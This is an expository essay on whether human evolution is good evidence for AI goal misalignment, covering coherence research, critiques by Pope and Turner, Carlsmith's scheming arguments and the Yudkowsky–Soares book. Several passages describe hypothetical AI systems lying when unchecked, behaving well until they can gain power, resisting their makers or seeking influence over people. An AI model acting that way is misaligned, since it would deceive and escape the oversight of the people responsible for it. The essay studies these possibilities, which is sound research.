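Humans also created much of their new environment themselves, whereas beetles had no part in designing the bottle and the CoinRun agents did not move the coin. People invented condoms, sweeteners and central heating because they wanted the results. This makes human drives look better in some ways, since a heated house lets someone live in the Arctic without any new response to cold. It makes them look worse in others, because manufacturers have searched for products that satisfy a drive as cheaply as possible. We can't infer from either effect what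 would happen to a planner in an unfamiliar place that nobody had arranged to suit it.

Burke and Wills were closer to that situation. They wanted to live and could see that they were dying, but they lacked knowledge of the plant. That is a failure of capability, the opposite of the pattern that worries Soares and Yudkowsky.

A cleaner test would keep the drives and the environment the same and change only the amount of planning. The honey model does this, but it has only one taste and two possible acts. Its planner can therefore judge the honey more accurately, but it can't find a new way to get the taste without the honey.

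## Whether search makes goals coherent

The fourth step of the argument from human evolution is that being able to search over plans does not ensure coherent goals outside the conditions that shaped the planner. People usually support this step with the example of contraception, which is evidence about faithfulness rather than coherence. A couple who would rather climb mountains than have children may still have coherent goals, so we need to check separately whether planning makes goals coherent.

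### A dieter and a father

Goals can fail to be coherent in at least three ways.

- **Inconsistent choices.** Someone who prefers cake to fruit, fruit to crisps and crisps to cake has no ranking of snacks. If she starts with cake and pays 10p for each swap to something she likes better, three swaps will leave her with cake again and 30p poorer.
- **Instability across contexts.** A choice should not depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of the dishes on a menu. It can be hard to tell what is irrelevant, though. A guest who takes a biscuit from a full plate but leaves the last one is being polite, not inconsistent.
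- **Instability over time.** Someone who decides in the morning to do something later should still want to do it when the time comes, unless she has learned something new or her needs have changed.

Suppose a dieter walks home past a bakery. At breakfast, she valued a day without a bun at 5 and a day with one at 3. Outside the bakery, the smell raises the value of a day with a bun to 7, so she now prefers to have one, even though she has learned nothing new about buns from the smell. Her choices are consistent at any one moment, but they are not stable across contexts or over time.

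She could take a longer way home, which would make the day worth 1 less. If she thinks only about the walk, she will take the short way, expecting a day worth 5, and end up with one worth 3. If she looks one step further ahead and realizes that she would buy the bun on the short way, she will compare 3 with 5 − 1 = 4 and take the long way. Planning makes her behaviour more coherent, because she now does what she wanted at breakfast, but her desires are as unstable as before.

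A devoted father passes all three checks. He would give up golf for a promotion, give up a promotion for his daughter's health, and give up golf for her health. He still puts her first after moving to a new city, and when she is fifteen and not speaking to him. Over eighteen years he goes from changing nappies to helping with physics homework, always for her sake.

It is less clear that planning is what makes goals coherent. A father who gets up at night for a crying baby rarely compares the alternatives first. His goals may be coherent because his love is strong and steady. An adoptive father can pass the same checks for coherence even though his daughter carries none of his genes, so passing them is not evidence that a person's goals are faithful to what evolution selected for.

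### Why search cannot make goals faithful by itself

A planner chooses a plan by this rule:

best plan = arg max over *p* of *V*(predicted outcome of *p*)

Here *p* is a possible plan and *V* is the evaluation. A planner who considers more plans, or predicts their results better, will find plans that score higher on *V*. The procedure never compares *V* with what selection favoured. A planner could find out what selection had favoured and pursue it, but only if doing so already scored highly on *V*.

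The fourth step therefore combines two claims. The first is that search cannot by itself make goals faithful, which follows from what search is; the human case only illustrates it. The second, about whether search makes goals more coherent, is harder to settle because people can use some of their values to criticize others.

### How planning could bring goals together

Planning forces people to make trade-offs. Someone choosing a flat has to weigh the rent against the journey to work and the size of the kitchen. Making many such choices should help people put different values on a common scale. And someone who notices that she has paid 30p to get her own cake back has a good reason to make her preferences consistent.

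People can also reflect on the desires themselves. In *The Robot's Rebellion*, the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich describes humans as robots that genes built to carry them, but argues that our capacity for analytic reasoning lets us rebel against them. Susan Blackmore explains this with Stanovich's image of a leash. Genes can keep a bacterium on a short leash by specifying exactly what it does in each situation, but more complex and longer-lived creatures need a longer one. Similarly, NASA's engineers could not drive a Mars explorer like a car because signals take too long to arrive, so they had to give it general goals and the intelligence to pursue them.

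A creature whose genes control its behavior only loosely can have goals that conflict with spreading those genes. Prospect's *what drives the human*, a review of Stanovich's book, gives contraception as an example. People can also act against their own goals, such as by buying a chocolate bar they had resolved not to buy. Stanovich attributes such failures to a set of automatic mental systems, which analytic thinking can sometimes override.

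Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* connects this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order and second-order desires. A heroin addict may want heroin but wish he did not. Frankfurt called someone who only follows first-order desires a "wanton". A person who reflects can try to bring the two levels into line, which Robert Nozick called the "rational integration" of desires. But this coherence may well make people less faithful to what selection favoured. Ecoffet and colleagues similarly observe that reason originally served reproduction well, and that people now use it to question where their desires came from and whether those desires are worth having.

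*Value systematization*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, suggests how reflection could make goals coherent. An agent comes to treat its old values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, someone who cares about a local river, litter and whales may become an environmentalist. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many separate moral intuitions with a concern for total welfare. The agent has to balance simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

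Making goals simpler can mean losing an original value. In one of Ngo's examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty matters only for its results, and starts lying whenever it is useful. Ngo worries that something similar could happen to an AI system. If it valued emotional connections with people and appearing trustworthy, it might come to value influence over people in general, which would make its goals more coherent and much more dangerous.

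A reader of the essay asked why an agent that valued several things for their own sake would replace them with a broader value. The agent could instead use the broader value as a shortcut and keep checking it against the original ones. Someone who went into politics to help two friends might work to improve the whole economy, but would not have to start valuing the economy for its own sake.

Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict or when a case is unfamiliar. Two people who both value honesty may disagree about whether a misleading silence counts as a lie, and a general theory can settle the question. This is a good reason to systematize values to some extent, but people often go with whichever value feels stronger at the time instead. Ngo accepts that people rarely try to systematize their taste in food, and that the whole idea is speculative. Goals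 can also become narrower, as when someone who wants to do good in general comes to care mainly about one cause.

Other readers pointed out that educated Westerners are especially likely to justify their moral views by general principles. If so, the best human examples of systematization may be due more to education than to the ability to plan.

### How planning can leave goals in conflict

People plan for whichever desire is strongest at the time, so better planning can make them more effective at pursuing each of two conflicting desires. For example, a dieter can plan a longer route home to avoid a bakery, then use the same ability to get there before it closes when the craving is stronger.

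People can also use reasoning to excuse what they already want to do. Benjamin Franklin recalled in his autobiography that he had given up eating animals on principle, but then smelled cod frying on a boat. He remembered seeing smaller fish inside the cod's stomachs, and decided that if fish ate one another, he could eat them. He ate the cod, and reflected that reason is convenient because it lets us justify anything we feel like doing.

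Planning can also change the goals it started from. For example, a woman might take up running to lose weight and end up planning her holidays around races. Her goals would not be stable over time, but this seems harmless, since she would probably have approved of the change beforehand. It would be more troubling if a person took a job to help others and came to care mainly about promotion.

### Ranking sea anemones, people and companies

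In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked whether more intelligent things are generally more coherent. Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 machine learning models, living things, famous people and organizations. Five people ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single, consistent set of goals. Within each category, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

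The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have interpreted that question differently from one another. Sohl-Dickstein also noted that people may find it harder to understand what clever creatures are doing, so a crow might be just as coherent as a sea anemone even if it seems less so. A sufficiently intelligent agent might also notice and correct its own inconsistencies, which would reverse the trend.

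Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, followed up the survey with experiments on AI models. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose two models have to hit a target at 0. One always lands at 3, so its bias² is 9 and its variance is 0. The other lands at 3 half the time and at −3 the other half, so it is right on average, with a bias² of 0 and a variance of 9. Both have a total error of 9, but only the first model misses the same way every time. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

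They tested models including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same science question, which were similarly accurate. But giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced that share for all but one of them. Longer reasoning may therefore be partly a symptom, since a model that has lost track of the problem might both reason for longer and give more erratic answers.

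In the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were less inconsistent on easy questions and more inconsistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to that point, but bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

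*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that none of this measures incoherent goals. By the "Hot Mess" paper's definition, a rock is perfectly coherent, while a model that rarely makes mistakes could be very incoherent if those mistakes were random. One of the "Hot Mess" authors replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and that they had measured only how consistent a model's errors were from one attempt to the next. This seems a fair account of the experiments. Inconsistent errors don't imply incoherent goals, since a chess player can blunder in a different way each game while still wanting to win.

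In the discussion that followed, another reader defended the survey's idea of coherence but distinguished it from effectiveness. A baby can do only a few things, most of which help it get food or sleep. An adult can do far more, but the adult's work, hobbies and friendships may fit together less well. The adult is more effective at almost any project but, in this sense, less coherent. This distinction would fit the survey's results without implying that intelligent agents are any less dangerous.

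### Preferences in language models

Other researchers have studied models' choices, which is closer to testing their goals. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that language models' preferences were surprisingly consistent, and more so in larger models. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, then had 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, each model answered whichever question it preferred from each of 900 pairs. More capable models were less likely to have cycles in their preferences, like the one with cake, fruit and crisps.

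A model's choices can be free of cycles and still change with context. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) scored models on whether their choices between investments were free of cycles, and the scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. But their choices also depended on alternatives that should have been irrelevant, and all but one of the open-weight models tended to favour whichever option came first.

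Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values*, came closest to changing only the amount of thought. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose an outcome as the outcome improves. A model that chose the fourth version 50 per cent of the time and the fifth only 48 per cent failed for that alternative. The percentages below are the shares of cases in which the model passed.

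| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with reasoning, and the smallest model with reasoning beat both larger models without it. This is the best evidence here that thinking makes choices more coherent. Even with reasoning, the models failed in at least a quarter of cases, though the test is strict, since one small dip counts as a failure. The choices were also hypothetical, and reasoning in words is not necessarily a search over plans.

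Models are less stable over time. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that their personas drift during long conversations and long tasks. Developers also train models to be consistent, for example to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. A model's coherence may therefore come from this training rather than from any search it carries out.

### Blaming habits and cravings

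One defence of search is that people plan coherently, but habits and cravings then get in the way. This accounts well for someone who eats stale popcorn at the cinema out of habit, and fairly well for the chocolate bar. It does not account for contraception, which people plan, so if human goals are unfaithful to what evolution selected for, search is part of the explanation.

A couple who keep putting off having children are a better example of incoherence. At 28 they decide to start at 30, when they will have a bigger flat, and at 30 they decide to wait for a promotion at 32. Every delay is deliberate, yet they may end up with fewer children than they wanted at any point. They may have misjudged how much time they had, but they may also have preferred to wait another year each time the planned date arrived. In that case, their preferences would be unstable over time without any habit or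 sudden craving being involved.

The defence also treats cravings as separate from planning, but a craving can change the ranking that a planner uses. If search only compares plans and is not responsible for the ranking it applies, as one could reply, then it also cannot correct that ranking. This reply contradicts the fourth step, which claims that search keeps the ranking coherent.

### Whether coherent agents have to search

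Search could be necessary for coherent goals without guaranteeing them. If search were sufficient, every planner would have coherent goals, but a dieter can plan and still have conflicting goals. If search were necessary, nothing could pursue coherent goals in new settings without it. Testing this requires systems that do not search. Humans do search, so neither their successes nor their failures can show whether search is necessary.

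Simpler systems provide some evidence that goals can be coherent without search. The lunar lander with a fixed list of rules steered consistently towards red ground, even when it was a crater. Stanovich has argued that simpler animals often choose more consistently than people because they respond to less of the context and have no opinions about their own desires.

Fixed rules may stop working outside a certain range, though. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested models on choices between short-term and long-term options. Claude models were perfectly coherent when the time available was one to five years, apparently because they followed a simple rule of taking the short-term option whenever they had less than ten years. At longer horizons, where the rule no longer applied, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 chose according to the order in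 which the options appeared. The larger Opus 4.7 remained stable.

An agent can also have a consistent ranking without being able to act on it. If someone built a wall around the red crater, the lander would need a rule that happened to deal with walls, while a planner could work out a way over. Search therefore seems more important for reaching a goal in an unfamiliar place than for having a consistent goal. Defenders of search add that humans would be unlikely to have evolved to plan if simple rules had worked as well. This suggests that planning was useful to our ancestors, but not that coherence requires it.

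### Does the human example add anything?

A simpler argument for worrying about AI, which doesn't rely on the human case, is that many different goals can fit the same training, as with CoinRun. If trainers reward a system for answering truthfully whenever they know the answer, they may get a truthful system or one that lies whenever they cannot check.

One sceptic accepts this argument but doubts that human indifference to genes strengthens it. If people cared only about preserving their genes, we might expect by analogy that training would produce AI systems that cared only about preserving their own weights, and these would have an obvious reason to resist their makers. It seems odd to be alarmed by people's indifference to their genes if the opposite finding would have been more alarming. The sceptic admits that this argument feels a little like sophistry.

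The argument depends on what genes correspond to in the analogy. If they correspond to the task the trainers chose, and the trainers chose well, a system that cared only about that task would be a good outcome.

The sceptic also points to cases where selection worked roughly as a trainer would hope. People who set themselves on fire left fewer descendants, and nearly everyone now dislikes the idea. Most people are very reluctant to kill, even though violence was sometimes advantageous. On high estimates, there may have been one killing for every four of our ancestors. The reluctance seems weaker for unfamiliar methods, such as a drone strike rather than a rock. The sceptic gives the human case a B minus as evidence that trainers could produce a non-violent AI by rewarding non-violence.

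The best reply is that the human example counts against the hope that the intended goal will emerge even when many goals fit the same training. Someone might expect this because the intended goal is the simplest, or because an intelligent system will work out what its training was for and adopt that as its goal. Humans did work out what selection had favoured, and almost none of them adopted it as their goal. This single case shows that understanding the intended goal does not guarantee wanting it, though it does not show how often a system will understand the goal without wanting it.

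## Genomes, brains and network weights

People worked out what selection had favoured only in the last two centuries, long after their drives had formed, whereas a neural network can learn what its trainers want while training is still shaping its goals. The fifth step of the argument from human evolution, which applies the evidence about humans to trained networks, therefore depends on how much evolution and network training have in common.

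That step combines two claims. The first, about search, is that a network that plans well may still rank outcomes in ways its trainers did not intend, and planning will not correct the ranking. The second, about drift, is that the network's goals will end up roughly as far from what training rewarded as human goals are from inclusive fitness. A difference between brains and networks can weaken one claim without affecting the other.

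### A small genome and a large brain

Selection changes which gene variants are common, rather than adjusting any individual's brain. Those genes carry instructions for growing a brain with circuits that treat sugar, warmth or pain as good or bad, and with rules for strengthening or weakening the connections between neurons. The brain then learns for a lifetime, but what it has learned is lost at death, and the next generation starts again from the genes.

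Gradient descent directly changes the weights of the network that will make the next decision. A thought experiment in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) suggests what this would be like for a person. An altruist agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away afterwards. Whenever the stacking goes better than expected, a machine adjusts the altruist's neurons to make the same behaviour more likely, and whenever it goes worse, less likely. Carlsmith doubts that the altruist would come out with the same values and only a better technique. The altruist would probably also have come to love well-stacked bricks. A couple who use contraception leave fewer copies of their genes, but evolution does not adjust their brains in response.

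The three things that learn also differ greatly in size.

| | Approximate size | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Human genome | 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits | Selection, over generations |
| Human brain | 100 trillion synapses | Learning, over a lifetime |
| Large neural network | 1 trillion weights | Gradient descent, over a training run |

The figure for synapses comes from a comment on the essay *The heritability of human values*. The comment compares it with about 25,000 genes. The leading AI companies do not publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K2, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion weights.

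A genome is far too small to contain a wiring diagram of the brain. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so specifying which one a synapse connects to takes 36 bits. Doing this for 100 trillion synapses would take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 600,000 times what the genome holds. Genes therefore have to rely on general rules. According to a guess in the same comment, thousands of lines of code could describe our inborn reward circuits, while a description of everything an adult likes and wants would need millions or billions.

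A trillion weights, at 8 bits each, can store as much data as 1,300 genomes, and gradient descent can change every weight. Limited space is therefore a reason for evolved drives to be crude, but not for a network's goals to be. This weakens the claim about drift only a little, because a network with room for the intended goal also has room for a great many others. Size doesn't affect the claim about search.

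### One formula for both

The two processes look more alike in mathematics. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives a formula that covers natural selection, gradient descent and many other methods:

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* is whatever changes, such as the average traits of a population or the weights of a network. The force, *f*, is how steeply performance improves as *θ* changes, and *M* rescales *f*. The bias, *b*, covers other steady influences, such as momentum from earlier steps, and *ξ* is random noise.

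In natural selection, *M* is the variation in the population. For a single trait, leaving out bias and noise, the formula becomes

change in the average = slope × variance

Suppose that each extra centimetre of height raises relative fitness by 0.001, and that heights have a variance of 49 cm² (a standard deviation of 7 cm). If children inherit the whole difference, the average rises by 0.049 cm in a generation. If everyone were the same height, the variance would be 0 and selection could not raise the average until mutations produced differences in height, however useful height was. Gradient descent does not need variation among networks, because it works on one network at a time and calculates the slope directly.

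Frank says the formula is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It would hold whether goals drifted a long way or not at all, so it is not evidence for or against either claim. But it does help locate the problem, because the force comes from performance in the situations the learner actually meets. If two goals do equally well there, no force favours either, and bias and noise determine which one results. Evolution and training have different biases and different noise, so there is no reason to expect them to produce the same goal in such cases.

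Frank also separates learning that descendants inherit from learning that they do not. When learning is not inherited, an individual's success depends on its starting point plus everything it learns, but it passes on only the starting point. Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan showed in the 1980s that this kind of learning can still speed up evolution. In Frank's simplified version of their model, each individual inherits a string of 20 bits, and only one of about a million possible strings brings any benefit. Selection alone has almost no chance of finding it. If individuals can also try changes to their own string during life, those born close to the right string will often find it and have more offspring. For example, if learning covered all 1,351 strings within three bits of the starting one, about one random individual in 776 would succeed.

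If parents don't pass on what they learn, a population evolves a better starting point for learning over time. If they do, their descendants also inherit answers to the particular problem. Human genes fit the first case, while ordinary training fits the second because it keeps every change to the weights.

### Lifetimes of learning thrown away

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks this difference explains most of what people find alarming in the human case. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, starts with the sudden rise of human abilities, which Soares and others expect AI to repeat. If a brain makes only two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. In most species, death wipes out the results. Humans got around this by teaching one another. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation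 learns, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers already keep what their networks learn, so no comparable reserve of wasted learning is waiting for a network to discover it. (Pope allows that AI progress could speed up for other reasons, such as AI systems doing AI research, which they now do.)

Pope thinks human goals ended up far from fitness for a related reason. To repeat what evolution did, a developer would have to build a second learner inside the first, give it a reward that left out what the developer wanted, let it make about a billion adjustments for each one the developer made, and never step in. Pope compares taking lessons from this to studying a car company whose cars blew up because it used landmines as hubcaps, a mistake other car makers can simply avoid. Researchers have tried training methods with an inner learner, but one that used 10 to 40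 times as much computing on the inner learner worked about as well with nearly all of that learning removed.

Pope also denies that modern life tests people's goals in a new environment. The CoinRun agents had finished training when researchers moved the coin, but a woman born in 1990 got her values from growing up in the modern world. Comparing her with a forager means comparing two separate training runs, not one trained system in two environments.

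This seems right about someone born in 1990, but it does not fit the first users of the pill. Millions of American women were taking it by 1965, five years after it went on sale, and all of them had grown up without it. Adults go on learning, but these women already had most of their values when the pill appeared. Birth rates in later generations are harder to interpret, since those people also grew up among smaller families.

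*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* points out that Pope concludes that the human case supports nobody's forecast, not that evolution favours optimists. One reader doubted that culture explains everything, because human abilities seem to have leapt again once enough people with modern minds came together. That objection concerns abilities and does not count against Pope's account of goals.

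Another reader wondered whether newer AI models have brought the two levels back. Developers now train models to reason at length before they answer, and much of what a model works out is lost once the problem is over. The reply was that training can reinforce the reasoning itself, whereas selection cannot copy a person's experiences into their children's genes. A model also starts each problem with far more concepts than the few a newborn has. The resemblance is therefore partial, but it would grow if developers scored only the final result of increasingly long stretches of work.

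If Pope is right, the claim about drift loses much of its support, because genes influence human values through two stages of learning and gradient descent has only one. The claim about search is unaffected, because a planner uses the ranking it has, however many stages produced it. A character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* makes roughly this reply, accepting that selection and gradient descent differ but pointing out that parental love has diverged from fitness as industrial society has given parents more ways to help their children. More options will expose any gap between a planner's ranking and what training rewarded, but the reply does not show how wide that gap will be in a network.

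### What genes can refer to

Alex Turner worked with Pope on an account of human values called shard theory, as *The heritability of human values* explains. In 2022, Turner identified another obstacle for genes. He argues that they probably cannot wire fear to the thought of dying, even though that seems a natural explanation for why people fear death.

1. Most of what people know about the world is probably in the cortex, whose connections are close to random at first.
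2. A concept such as death forms there through learning, and nothing fixes in advance which neurons will store it or how.
3. A gene that attached fear to the concept would need instructions for finding it in any brain.
4. Genes can, however, build circuits onto nerve cells whose position is predictable, such as those that carry signals from the eye. A circuit of this kind could respond to anything that looks like a baby's face.

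Turner compares genes to a programmer who wants an AI to value trees. The AI will learn what a tree is, but the programmer can't write code before training that will find that concept inside the AI. By the same reasoning, no gene can detect that someone is thinking about their family, planning to cheat on a partner or talking to a person of higher status.

This would explain why so many drives depend on simple cues that the senses detect directly, such as sweetness, a shared childhood home and the polarized light that draws mayflies. It would also explain why technology can so often supply a cue without the thing it used to accompany.

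Selection has had a very long time to get around this obstacle. If the concept of a person usually formed in about the same part of the brain, genes could build a circuit there. Turner answers that the brains of people born blind develop very differently, so such a circuit would often miss the concept, yet blind people care about others too. In 2022 Turner put the chance that genes have access to several concepts of this kind at under 4 per cent, but raised it to 30 per cent in October 2024, after researchers found a way to steer what a network learns into chosen parts of it, which suggests that genes might do something similar. Snakes may be an easy exception, because a long, coiled shape is simple enough for a circuit near the eyes to detect.

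*The heritability of human values* draws on behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences between people, to criticize shard theory. Twin studies do find genetic influences on many attitudes, but a gene can influence a value without referring to it. For example, a variant that makes sweet things more rewarding could help turn someone into a pastry cook without specifying anything about pastry.

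Gradient descent calculates how each weight affects the error, so it can change a concept's role without first finding the weights that store it. This removes one cause of drift, but training can still strengthen the wrong concept, as it did in CoinRun. Turner finds the human case somewhat encouraging, because most people care about others even though genes had much the same difficulty as AI developers. These points do not affect the claim about search.

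### Reward in place of fitness

In an earlier essay, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope proposes comparing a network's training with one person's life.

| | Comparison with evolution | Comparison with a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| What does the shaping | Natural selection | Learning in the brain |
| What it reinforces | Inclusive fitness | Whatever sets off the brain's reward circuits |
| What comes out | Human drives | A person's values |
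| Cases to study | One species | Billions of people |

Pope adds that researchers can watch people learn, and even experiment on them, but can only reconstruct what happened to our ancestors. Pope roughly weighted the evidence about how trained goals turn out, giving 60 per cent to human learning, 4 per cent to evolution and the rest to other sources, such as economics and existing AI systems. In a later note in the essay, Pope shifts much of the weight to results from machine learning.

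Humans look better in this comparison. People's values are usually clearly connected to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving a dog is unlikely to want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that enormous power would change that. Some changes to the reward circuits also leave people's values intact. People born blind never get the rewards that depend on sight, such as the one from seeing a baby's face, but as far as anyone can tell they are no less kind than sighted people.

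But people do not maximize reward either. Pope imagines a button that would stimulate someone's reward circuits as strongly as possible but also kill a member of their family. Most people would refuse to press it. Neuroscientists who could probably arrange to have their own brains stimulated without killing anyone do not do so. Opioids are the closest widely available equivalent, and some people become addicted to them, but most people who have never tried heroin do not want to.

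Refusing the button is a failure by the standard of reward, but trainers might not see it that way. They use reward to teach a system something else, and would be glad if it kept to what it had learned and left its own scoring alone. In one online exchange about the analogy, a commenter therefore kept both comparisons, matching evolution to AI research as a whole and a lifetime to a single training run. On this view, people's values differ both from what would bring them the most reward and from what would spread their genes, and the commenter expected AI systems to show both gaps. Another participant expected the gap between an AI's values and its makers' wishes to be far smaller than the gap between human values and genetic fitness.

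The comparison with learning over a lifetime weakens the claim about drift but does not refute it. One writer who finds the evolutionary analogy unhelpful still thinks, based on how people learn, that AI systems may come to care about odd things that happened to accompany reward in training. The comparison strengthens the claim about search. Someone who understands exactly what the button does, and could plan a way to reach it, will plan to keep away from it. Their planning serves the values they have learned, and the reward that produced those values no longer directs it.

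### Concepts that came too late

Nobody 100,000 years ago had the concept of inclusive fitness. Pope argues that selection therefore could not have made people want it. Some people may have loved their children more than others did, but nobody cared about fitness as such, so the variance in caring about fitness was zero. By the formula for a single trait, its average could not change. Turner applies similar reasoning to the brain, arguing that if reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, it can't strengthen a thought that nobody has.

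Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019, in a passage that Pope quotes, that early humans could not learn from their senses that DNA existed or how their actions affected it. For early humans to desire genetic fitness, their genes would have had to supply a complete model of both. Food and pain need much less description because people can see food and feel pain.

Language models acquire concepts in a different order. They first learn to predict huge amounts of human writing, and developers then train them to behave in particular ways. By that time a model already has some idea of what honesty is. Carlsmith estimates how much of a model such a concept takes up. If a model with a trillion weights devotes at most 1 per cent of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes up no more than a million weights, or a millionth of the model. Making the concept into a goal should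 take far less information, since the model can reuse what it has already learned. 50 bits are enough to pick out one concept from 2⁵⁰, or about a thousand trillion.

Training can pick out the wrong concept just as easily, however. A model trained on text about honesty has also been trained on text about flattery, office politics and how companies train AI models. Carlsmith mainly worries about a model that, like the strawberry robot, behaves well only until it has a chance to gain power.

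Another good objection, from the human side, is that our ancestors knew what grandchildren were, even if they did not know about genes. Wanting as many surviving grandchildren as possible would have been very close to wanting fitness, but selection did not produce people who wanted that either. The reader who raised this objection finds the thought of two grandchildren nicer than the thought of none, but the thought of a hundred worse, and is motivated far more day to day by wanting to read books.

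The writer who received this objection replied that having the concept is only the first of several requirements. People must also sometimes want the thing, plan for it, carry out the plans and do better as a result, and genetic differences must make all this more or less likely. The desire for grandchildren may have failed to meet one of the later requirements. Judging by the models of bounded planners, one possible reason is that a person who can't foresee what leads to grandchildren does better with a liking for food, sex and friends. The objector suggested similar reasons, including too little time to think and the difficulty of changing genes in a way that strengthens one desire and weakens the rest.

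Our ancestors' lack of a concept of fitness explains why people did not evolve to want fitness itself, but not why they have such a mixture of other desires. Networks that learn the relevant concepts early avoid the first problem, but they may still end up with a mixture of goals, because they too have limited time to think and training often builds on whatever a network already does. Having the concepts early therefore weakens the claim about drift, though by less than Pope's argument alone would suggest. It does not weaken the claim about search, since people who have the concept of fitness rarely make it their goal.

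### Selecting brains directly

Carlsmith imagines removing both obstacles by having selection act directly on whole brains that already contain the concept of fitness, rather than through genes. It is then easier to imagine humans evolving to value something very close to fitness. Carlsmith notes that this would have been a small change, since people already value having children and belonging to a flourishing family.

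Suppose adult brains reproduce by copying themselves, memories and values included. Out of every 100,000 brains, 100 care about fitness itself, 10,000 love children so much that they leave as many copies per brain as the first group, and the other 89,900 do neither. Brains in the first two groups each leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than brains in the third. After 72 generations, both groups have grown about 955 times as much as the third, but the brains that love children still outnumber those that care about fitness by 100 to 1.

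| What the brain cares about | Share at the start | Share after 72 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness itself | 0.1% | 1% |
| Children | 10% | 98% |
| Neither | 89.9% | 1% |

Direct selection has almost eliminated the brains that cared about neither children nor fitness. If selection had acted through genes, and the brains had no concept of fitness, the top row would have stayed at zero. But there are still a hundred brains that love children for each one that cares about fitness, because the two kinds haven't differed in any way that selection could act on.

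Carlsmith makes a similar point about training. If Bob has ten Mexican restaurants and a hundred Chinese ones within ten miles of home, the nearest is probably Chinese, even though no single Chinese restaurant is more likely to be nearest than any Mexican one. Likewise, if many unintended goals would earn full reward, training may reach one of them first. Carlsmith also warns against relying too much on such counts. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ unintended goals for each intended one, a hundred training steps that each ruled out half of the unintended goals would leave only one for each intended goal, and a large training run has far more than a hundred steps.

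Each of those steps needs some difference in performance, but the difference can be small. If the brains that cared about fitness left 1 per cent more copies than those that loved children, they would catch up in about 463 generations. They would catch up much sooner if they could donate to a sperm bank.

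## Blind selection and deliberate training

A breeder who wanted brains that cared about fitness itself could offer every brain the chance to donate to a sperm bank and keep only those that eagerly accepted. Most of the brains that merely loved children would decline, so one round, rather than 463 generations, could separate two groups that behave almost alike in ordinary life. Our ancestors never faced such a test, because sperm banks did not exist and natural selection has no foresight. AI developers can anticipate new environments to some extent, and they can test, inspect and retrain a system before releasing it. If this difference matters enough, human goals are weak evidence of how far a network's goals will drift from what its developers wanted.

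### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares think deliberate training does not make enough of a difference. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers, they argue that an AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone if a company built it with anything like current methods. They present the evolutionary analogy in chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", roughly as follows.

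1. Gradient descent adjusts a network according to its outward behaviour and the results of that behaviour.
2. If developers are training a helpful assistant, this strengthens whatever internal machinery happens to draw cheerful responses from users and avoid angry ones.
3. That machinery need not amount to caring about cheerful users, just as a taste for sugar does not amount to caring about nutrition.
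4. A more capable system could invent things that suit the machinery better than any real user does, as people invented ice cream and sucralose.
5. Nobody can work out in advance what those things would be, and they are very unlikely to be what people want.

For example, an assistant might come to like being thanked. While it can only answer questions, it gets thanked by answering them well. If it could run its own computers, it might prefer to fill them with simulated users who thank it constantly.

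AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* compares training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight, which takes little knowledge of how the plant works. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares used Oreos and Doritos to explain the fourth step. Our ancestors' enjoyment of sweet and fatty food differed only slightly from a desire to eat healthily, but the difference became large once people had the technology to make such snacks.

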